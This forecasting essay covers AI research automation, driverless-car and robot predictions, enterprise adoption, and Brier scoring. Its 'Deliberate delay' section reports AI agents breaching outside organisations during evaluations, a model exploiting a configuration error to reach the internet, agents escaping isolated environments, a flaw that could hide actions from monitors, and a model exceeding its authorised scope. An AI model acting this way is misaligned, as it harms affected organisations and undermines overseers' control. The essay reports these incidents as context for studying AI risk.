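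The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects faster change. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks that AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. This isn't a median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a takeover depends on what AI systems try to do and whether people can stop them, as well as on how good they are at research.

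The strongest empirical objection to the early dates is that AI may not develop research taste that quickly. In the typical run of the filtered AI Futures Model, AI had the taste of an average researcher at the company by September 2026. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. However, recent models did badly when Kinniment and colleagues had them design AI evaluations. If that is a fair test of taste, February 2027 looks too early. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real research tasks also suggests that the date is too early.

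### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Whether progress keeps accelerating after research is automated depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI does more research, but the easiest improvements may run out, so each further gain takes more work.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven, so progress speeds up. If each requires three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even without human delays.

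| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.75 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |

Forecasters call accelerating AI progress a software-only singularity if it happens without any increase in computing power. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if such a singularity occurs, so its prediction isn't evidence that one will occur.

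The table also assumes that AI researchers always have enough computing power for their experiments. If they don't, doubling the number of AI researchers would produce less than twice as much useful research. More chips would help, but a company can copy an AI researcher more easily than it can build a data centre.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of new methods, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks too, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table best matches Anthropic's experience.

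## Forecasts for driverless vehicles and robots

Forecasts about driverless vehicles go back further than forecasts about automated AI research, most of which concern years still to come. Many of the dates forecast for driverless vehicles have passed, so we can check how well people predicted when machines would act alone in the physical world.

### A bet about a baby's driving licence

In November 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet the writer Ryan Avent $500 that Avent's infant daughter would need to learn to drive. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent wins if, on her 16th birthday in 2026, someone with no licence can get into a car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The trip must be legal, and the car must be on general sale or available as a taxi, so a prototype or a limited trial wouldn't count. Nobody may help to guide the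 car "either in the car or over the air".

Lee won easily in March 2026. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had just reached ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, but Washington and Philadelphia weren't among them.

In 2010 Lee had given four reasons for his side. Cars still needed a person for bad weather and other tricky situations, turning a prototype into a product takes longer than people expect, manufacturers would face huge lawsuits, and regulators would be timid. National Review found the last two points particularly strong. Lee also expected the technical and legal problems to come one after the other, because lawmakers wouldn't start a serious debate until prototypes were about as safe as human drivers.

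Lee and Avent discussed the bet again on Lee's podcast, *AI Summer*. The episode notes describe Lee as "right for the wrong reasons", because regulation had held the technology back less than logistics and the many different unusual situations had.

Lee also made a broader forecast, without betting on it, that turned out to be wrong. He doubted that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s. Waymo opened fully autonomous rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to Silicon UK's *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May*. By March 2026, someone without a licence could nap in a Waymo while it drove across San Francisco. If the two men had bet on that trip, the outcome would have depended on whether Waymo's remote staff count as help "over the air".

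### What executives promised

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made some of the best-known forecasts, which DSHR's Blog (2025) lists and quotes. Chris Urmson led Google's driverless car project before he ran Aurora. His forecast about his own son gave the technology about five years to mature, according to *Teaching my kids not to drive* (2016).

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
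|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Musk | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Tesla didn't have it by the end of 2017 |
| By October 2016 | Urmson | His 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | By 2020 Waymo gave hundreds of driverless rides a week, in one metro area |
| October 2016 | Musk | By the end of 2017, a drive from Los Angeles to Times Square "without the need for a single touch" | Tesla didn't make the drive by then |
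| March 2018 | Musk | By the end of 2019, self-driving for "essentially all modes of driving" | In late 2025, Tesla's taxis in Austin still carried a safety monitor |

In June 2016 Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said it was less than two years from being safer than a human driver. He expected regulators to need at least another year after that. Lee disagreed with him about almost everything else, but also expected the law to lag behind the technology.

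In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduces a chart of 20 predictions by major executives from 2017. Eighteen had deadlines in or before 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true. Such a chart probably overrepresents bold claims, so it is better evidence about the people who shaped public expectations than about engineers in general.

In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, programmer Jeff Atwood announced a $10,000 bet with fellow programmer John Carmack. Carmack wins if Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere, are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that nobody yet claimed to have reached Level 5.

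### Brooks scores himself

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such forecasts are easier to get right, because they are correct even if the event comes late or never. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was still under 8.5% in 2025, so he counts the forecast as correct, though he admits he was far too optimistic.

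Brooks's clearest miss was his overly pessimistic prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". But he hasn't marked the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the rider wants (they rarely drop him at his own door, for example).

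He was less strict about another prediction, that driverless taxis would serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he agreed to count services that use remote staff and still declared the prediction correct 18 months early. If he applied the same standard to the 2032 prediction, it could be right only because of the awkward drop-off points.

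Brooks based his early call on the assumption that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and couldn't plausibly grow fivefold in 2027. By November, Waymo was operating in 15 metro areas (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It would now need to grow by a factor of 3.3, or less if several of the 100 biggest cities lie in one metro area. Brooks will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

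### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It passed 250,000 in April 2025, so its ridership grew fivefold in 11 months and then took almost another year to double.

California's regulators publish more detail. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 47.9% of them without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or cars may have been moving around to prepare new areas.

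Waymo's competitors are much smaller. Brooks describes Amazon's Zoox as serving small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin in November, and federal safety regulators opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers over 270 million miles in five metro areas, up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. These figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. A difference this large can't be due to chance, but it could be partly due to the choice of human drivers for comparison, and Waymo did the analysis itself. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than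 Human Drivers?*, accepts that there are good reasons to think computers can drive more safely, such as the fact that they are never drunk, but argues that the question is still open.

California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, less than two months after the company published those results. On 5 November three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incident. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on ordinary streets.

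The ban is consistent with the safety results, because a fleet can have a very good average record and still mishandle one situation nearly every time it occurs. Waymo only began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles presumably came from slower streets.

### Who helps when a Waymo stops

Brooks distinguishes three groups of people who help Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look at images from a car's cameras and tell it, for instance, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers receive about $20 for small jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

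The California data record 161,824 stops for remote assistance from July to September, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one every 206 miles. Brooks had reported a belief that cars need help every few miles. The recorded stops are less frequent than that, but cars may also request advice without stopping.

The data allow a rough estimate of the remote staff's workload, though they don't include the ratio of staff to cars. The stops averaged 73 an hour across the state. If each took five minutes, about six people working at any one time could handle the average load for a fleet with more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone. That would be far less human input than one driver per car.

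However, average demand is a poor guide to how many staff Waymo needs. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections until the company suspended its service.

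Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would request human help less often. This reduces human input, but it may also remove a safeguard. Requests can fall either because the cars have improved or because the company has set them to make fewer.

Brooks argues that a car with this kind of help is somewhat less than Level 4. Waymo could reply that the car still does the steering and braking, and that Level 4 requires it to reach a safe stop by itself. Remote staff also reduce the savings from removing the driver, so Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money.

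### Why the dates slipped

Rare events cause much of the delay, because a small test fleet seldom encounters them. Suppose a situation comes up once every 10 million miles. A company that tests for one million miles has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. At its summer mileage, Waymo's California fleet would see it about once a month. Some problems therefore appear only after a service has grown, so successful tests make a product seem closer to finished than it is.

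In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 after cars entered closed freeway ramps and construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that the cars returned to freeways in July, but the fix was evidently incomplete, because three entered another construction zone in November.

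It also takes an enormous number of miles to show statistically that a car is safe. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a study that put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that a fleet has no fatal crashes at all. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash would be:

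chance = e^(−n / 100 million)

For this chance to fall to 5%, n has to be:

n = 100 million × ln(20) ≈ 300 million miles

Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's 270 million miles would fall slightly short of the requirement. With one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 470 million miles.

Showing that a fleet is only somewhat safer than human drivers takes far longer. Over 6.8 billion miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about 68 fatal crashes, and one that was 20% safer would have about 54. A fleet that was no safer would have 54 or fewer by chance about 5% of the time. At the rate Waymo drove in California last summer, 6.8 billion miles would take 51 years. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same throughout, but companies keep changing it. Because fatal crashes are so rare, Waymo's best evidence concerns injuries, which happen often enough to measure.

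A company also has to repeat much of its testing in new places, so an executive who forecasts from the first successful city can easily overlook the years needed for the next 50. Brooks saw Waymos with human drivers all along the peninsula south of San Francisco during 2025, before the company announced driverless operation there in November. Waymo is preparing for Toronto but doesn't expect its first riders there until 2028. It also runs its system with a specialist aboard at first when it adopts a new type of vehicle, as with the Hyundai IONIQ 5 in July 2026.

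Regulatory approval has mattered, though less than Lee expected. California allowed thousands of driverless rides a day while the technology was still improving, so the technical and legal work overlapped. In August 2026 the state approved an expansion that raised the number of counties in Waymo's reports from five to 18. A regulator imposed the freeway ban after approval, in response to particular failures. Lee had also guessed that an authoritarian Asian country might be first to accept driverless cars, but the public could already use them in Phoenix in 2020.

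Waymo's taxis carried passengers on city streets for years before taking them onto freeways, and the company has twice had to take its cars off freeways. For taxis, this contradicts another common expectation, which one of Lee's readers expressed in 2010, that highways would be much easier for computers than ordinary streets.

### Robots in warehouses and homes

Robots already work for long periods without remote operators in orderly surroundings. Brooks says that mobile robots from his company Robust AI work without them in warehouses and factories across North America. These robots still rely on people for unusual situations, but any worker nearby can take hold of one and redirect it. An arm-and-torso robot from his previous company ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, the equivalent of four years without a break. Homes are less orderly, and the robots that have succeeded there do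 one simple job, such as the 55 million cleaning robots sold by another company that Brooks founded.

Delivery robots need more human help. Brooks counts at least three people for every food delivery: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who is ready to take over. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would routinely carry packages from a van to inside the front door before 2028. In summer 2026 he declared that prediction correct ahead of time too, because he had seen no plausible demonstration.

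Humanoid robots are further behind. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people remotely controlled the robots in every in-person demonstration of handling objects, and that companies planned to use remote operators when they put robots in customers' homes. Batteries lasted minutes, and a robot that fell needed a person to lift it back up. Some company leaders were cautious too. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer, saying the idea was right but the technology wasn't good enough.

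The forecasts differ widely. Brooks mentions a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US homes by 2030, or roughly 13 million robots. Brooks himself predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home would arrive no earlier than 2030 if expensive, and no earlier than 2035 if affordable. He now thinks those dates may have been too optimistic, because nobody has demonstrated the ability even in a laboratory. Brooks sells a competing kind of robot, so he has a reason to doubt humanoids, but he has also built and sold more humanoids than most of their advocates.

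Neither side has a trend line comparable to METR's time horizons. Brooks bases his argument on a list of abilities that humanoids lack, but the list doesn't show how fast companies are developing them. For cars, the nearest equivalent is the rate of remote assistance, which in California was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and a change in Waymo's instructions could change the rate. Collision data cover seven quarters, and Waymo's rate was lowest in the third quarter of 2026, at 6.0 per million miles. California counts any contact as a collision, however minor.

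A useful measure for humanoid robots would be how long one can do varied housework in an unfamiliar home before someone has to intervene. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new model in homes the manufacturers hadn't prepared. They would also need to count remote help as intervention, because a skilled operator could make an incapable robot look autonomous.

A shortage of data makes rapid progress less likely in robotics than it was with language models. Companies trained language models on text from the internet, but there is no comparably large collection of data on robots handling objects. The notes for Lee's interview with Divyansh Kaushik, an adviser on technology and national security, describe companies hiring people to wear exoskeletons to produce such data.

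### Lessons for software agents

The record of driverless cars applies best to software whose mistakes are serious and hard to undo, such as an agent that manages customer records and could delete the wrong ones. By the same calculation as for fatal crashes, a company would need about 30,000 tasks without a wrong deletion to be 95% confident that the agent makes this mistake in fewer than one task in 10,000. Those tasks would also have to include the odd requests and damaged files that occur in real use, which 1,000 tidy tests would not cover.

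A company could also advertise an agent as autonomous while its staff corrected the hard cases, and customers wouldn't know how much of the work still depended on people. A forecast of autonomous agents should therefore specify whether such help counts, as Lee's bet did for remote assistance.

But most software work is more forgiving than driving. An agent can work on a copy of the code, run the tests and try again, whereas a car can't undo a collision. A developer can also run 30,000 test tasks at once without endangering anyone. A new version that works can be released to customers in every city simultaneously, without new vehicles or depots. Agents could therefore become useful at failure rates that would be intolerable in a taxi, and the 16 years since Lee's bet are a poor estimate of how long that will take.

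After losing bets on driverless cars, Christiano writes in *Self driving car bets* that he now gives somewhat more weight to certain sceptical assumptions, but that his forecasts about AI have missed in both directions at similar rates. That small adjustment seems reasonable for software that people can test and discard, but the delays in driverless cars justify a larger one for agents that move money or change live medical records without review.

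## From technical ability to everyday use

Even after Waymo's cars could drive with nobody on board, the company had to prepare each new area and win approval there. So a forecaster who has a date for technical feasibility still needs to estimate how long people will take to build, buy and trust a working product. PwC warned that such constraints could hold automation back but gave no figure for the delay, while McKinsey did estimate it.

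### McKinsey's model of the delay

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, described its model in *A Future That Works* (2017). It divides work into about 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers or checking invoices, and dates each one in four steps:

1. Estimate when machines will have every ability the activity needs, such as understanding language or handling objects.
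2. Add the time and cost of combining those abilities into a working product.
3. Find the year when the product becomes cheaper than paying people to do the activity.
4. From that year, let use grow along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling.

McKinsey based the speed of the curve on 25 earlier technologies, which took about eight to 28 years to go from first sale to 90% adoption.

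The third step gives different dates for the same technology. Suppose an invoice-checking agent costs $400,000 to build and $5 to run for each hour of human work it replaces. If a clerk costs $25 an hour, the agent saves $20 an hour and pays for itself after 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten clerks. If a clerk costs $10 an hour, the agent saves only $5 an hour and takes 80,000 hours to pay for itself, or a year's work for 40 clerks. A small company in a low-wage country might never recover the cost, even if the agent works well.

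In 2017 McKinsey estimated that half of work activities could be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years. Six years later, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* gave a range of 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The estimate moved earlier mainly because generative AI had become better at understanding natural language, which is necessary for activities that take up 25% of work time. The phrase "could be automated" is misleading because it suggests only technical feasibility, while the dates also account for cost and adoption.

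McKinsey later estimated that already demonstrated technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours. This figure covers only the US, and the 2045 midpoint comes from a different study, so the two aren't exactly comparable. But if machines can already do more than half of the work, most of the wait until 2045 comes from the last three steps. A forecaster who disputed McKinsey's date would then have to argue mainly about prices and organisations rather than AI's abilities.

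### Half of firms by 2029, or never

The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic curve:

share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date, m is the date when the share reaches half its ceiling, and k determines how steep the curve is. Therefore ln(share / (ceiling − share)) rises by k each period, so two measurements and an assumed ceiling are enough to draw the whole curve.

The US Census Bureau's figures put the share of firms using AI at 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, on the same survey question. With a ceiling of 100%, the calculation is:

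November 2025: ln(18 / 82) = −1.516

July 2026: ln(22 / 78) = −1.266

The value rose by 0.251 in eight months, or about 0.031 a month. It reaches zero, which corresponds to half of all firms, after another 1.266 / 0.0313 ≈ 40 months, around the end of 2029. Other ceilings give other dates:

| Assumed ceiling | Share of firms in December 2027 | Half of all firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | End of 2029 |
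| 75% | 32% | May 2030 |
| 60% | 31% | Spring 2031 |
| 50% | 31% | Never |

Nobody knows the ceiling, and we won't be able to estimate it from the data soon. At the end of 2027 the four curves will still be within two percentage points of one another, a difference that a change in the survey's wording could easily hide. The dates also depend on how the shares were rounded. If the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, the first date in the table would be early 2029, and if they were 18.5% and 21.5%, it would be early 2031.

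These dates also don't show how autonomously firms use AI. A firm where one employee asks a chatbot to polish emails uses AI, but it hasn't let AI act alone. To forecast autonomous use, a statistician would need to track over several years the share of firms that let an AI system complete some kind of work without a person's approval.

### Agents in large companies

McKinsey's annual survey comes closer because it asks about agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people, collected between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. That is four times the Census figure, probably in large part because 595 respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, while most American firms are small.

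Among respondents from these large organisations, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This fits McKinsey's own model if agents are expensive to set up, since a large company can spread the cost over more work. But agents were still confined to parts of most companies. No more than 12% of all respondents reported using them at scale in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

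The survey defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". An agent can meet this definition and still wait for a person to approve each payment it prepares. The share of large organisations that let agents act alone at scale is therefore at most 40%, and could be far lower.

The companies that get the most out of AI also seem to plan human checks more carefully. Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and call its value significant. They were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most functions. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI system's output, for example to ensure accuracy, and much more likely to be guarding against unauthorised or unintended actions. Only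 92 respondents were high performers, and the survey can't show whether the checks caused their success, but the results are evidence against treating every approval step as a sign that a company is behind. Some companies may be able to use many agents because they know which actions to check.

Operating cost is another limit, which about a fifth of respondents said had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey explains that the price of processing each piece of text has fallen, but the amount of text that AI systems process has grown even faster. An agent that works for hours processes far more text than a chatbot that answers one question, so greater autonomy can raise total costs even as prices fall. High performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others.

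Wider use has changed employment less than managers expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

### How long users let agents run

Anthropic has more direct evidence because it can observe how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Its researchers measured turn length, which is how long the agent works before it stops or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to the unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki.

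It then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of work, and that after the holidays people went from hobby projects back to more tightly defined tasks at work. Both explanations attribute the fall to changes in who was using the models and for what, and the models themselves presumably hadn't become less capable.

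People also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, while Latent Space puts it at over 50% for experienced users. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new ones. They may be watching for mistakes instead of approving every action. If so, a forecaster who counted only approvals would overestimate the decline in human input.

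The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's study, reports that Anthropic's staff intervened in their AI agent's work an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Carelessness therefore apparently doesn't fully explain the drop in interventions, though the kinds of task staff gave the agent may also have changed.

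Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas each better model should have produced a jump if ability were the main limit. Anthropic also compares the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

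That comparison is weaker evidence. Anthropic warns, in a passage that Ftrain quotes, that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR's tests also have no real consequences, and nobody interrupts the agent. A median turn of 45 seconds doesn't prove that users distrust the agent either, since someone who asks for a one-line change has no hour-long task to delegate. There is probably an overhang, but these data don't show how large it is.

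Programmers are also unusually willing to hand over work. Mistakes in their work are often easy to reverse, and they use AI tools heavily, with Anthropic reporting an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicts that a new record for autonomy alone won't persuade American companies in general to hand over control.

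### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for a long delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products from it, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work and law around them. A better model speeds up the first stage, and perhaps the second, but the others depend on how quickly people and institutions adapt. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

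Factory owners at first put electric motors into buildings designed around a central steam engine, and gained little. Productivity rose substantially only after they had rearranged whole factories and retrained workers, which took about 40 years. In a modern parallel, nearly three quarters of high performers in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents.

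Organisations can't rely on test results alone, as a case from medicine shows. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. A hospital could discover this only by using the program on its own patients, and starting with all of them would have been reckless. Where errors are dangerous, users have to expand use slowly and watch the results. It takes months to see whether patients recover, and more intelligent software doesn't shorten that time.

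AI companies may be able to avoid most of this delay. They can use a new model before they sell it, their engineers know its weaknesses, and they don't need a customer's permission to change how they work. They also work largely with code, which a computer can test within minutes. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while the share of US firms using AI in any way rose by four percentage points in eight months. If AI research is what accelerates everything else, the trend at Anthropic matters more than the trend across US firms.

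Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that hospitals, courts and factories still have to adopt better AI, so faster research wouldn't speed up its use proportionally. That seems right for the physical work in PwC's autonomy wave, but it is a weak objection to a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to replace people in only one kind of company. Between these two cases, better agents could do some of the integration work that now delays adoption, such as connecting a company's old databases, and so shorten the second step of McKinsey's model. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had already built software with coding agents instead of buying it.

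### Deliberate delay

Even the AI companies stopped using some of their own systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR found that about 700 of them took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

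The companies responded by temporarily slowing down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause was two weeks long, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

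OpenAI paused again after the September incident. This time it also stopped its most capable models from using tools inside the company, so the pause affected its own research as well as future products. It had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, separately described a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

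Eleven days is about a tenth of the recent doubling time of METR's measured horizon, so even a complete halt of that length would barely change a forecast of ability. Withholding a finished model delays its use by customers, but need not delay research inside the company if staff can still use the model under supervision. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a decision could widen the gap between what AI companies do with AI and what everyone else does.

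On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more lasting slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force.

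OpenAI's training pauses had ended by December 2026. Outside evaluators and auditors may catch dangerous behaviour earlier, but neither they nor the accord limits how fast a company may train its models. In November, Lifland and colleagues were still asking companies to slow down.

A forecaster can treat deliberate delay as a separate probability. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. If the two events are independent, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%, which moves the median beyond 2027. But they probably aren't independent, because fast progress makes alarming incidents more likely, and those could prompt a slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 35% in the cases where the milestone would otherwise arrive in time, the overall chance falls to 39%.

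## Scoring forecasts after the fact

Anyone can score a forecast of "a 39% chance by the end of 2027" once the year is over, if they can tell whether the event happened. Many public predictions can't be scored because they lack an observable event, a date or a probability. Anthropic, for example, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but has to define the milestone more precisely before anyone could judge the prediction right or wrong. Redwood also wishes Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, because without them there is little to check before the deadline.

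### The Brier score

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

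The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample. Someone who gave the right answer a 72% chance every time would score 0.08, and someone who gave it 68% would score 0.10. Scores are comparable only if everyone answers the same questions, because easy questions lower everyone's score.

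In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when the Automated Coder milestone would be reached. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave it 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. If the chances rise evenly between those dates, Kokotajlo's forecast implies about 70% by the end of 2028 and Lifland's about 35%.

| By the end of 2028 | Kokotajlo's score (70%) | Lifland's score (35%) |
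|---|---|---|
| The Automated Coder has arrived | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| It hasn't | 0.49 | 0.12 |

If it hasn't arrived, Lifland has the better score, and Kokotajlo has missed his median by more than a year. But Kokotajlo gave this outcome a 30% chance and Lifland gave it 65%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Lifland's forecast by only about two to one. Their medians alone would be even less informative, because a 50% chance by a given date scores 0.25 whether or not the event has happened by then. A forecaster therefore has to give probabilities for other dates too.

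A long run of forecasts is better evidence of skill than a single forecast. Suppose there are 20 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 35%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 35%. On any single question, the forecaster who says 70% has a 35% chance of getting the better score. Over all 20, that forecaster wins only if at least 11 events happen, which has about a 5% chance. AI milestones, however, are related. If progress slows, a forecaster may miss 20 of them for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests.

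Counting hits is simpler but less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. That is a 57% success rate if partial hits get half credit. This rate would be poor for predictions that were nearly certain and excellent for predictions that most people gave a 20% chance.

### Checking PwC's waves

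Nobody can directly mark the figures for PwC's waves right or wrong, because a job's probability of automation can't be observed, even afterwards. This applies to both the 3% for the early 2020s, which is already due, and the 19% for the late 2020s.

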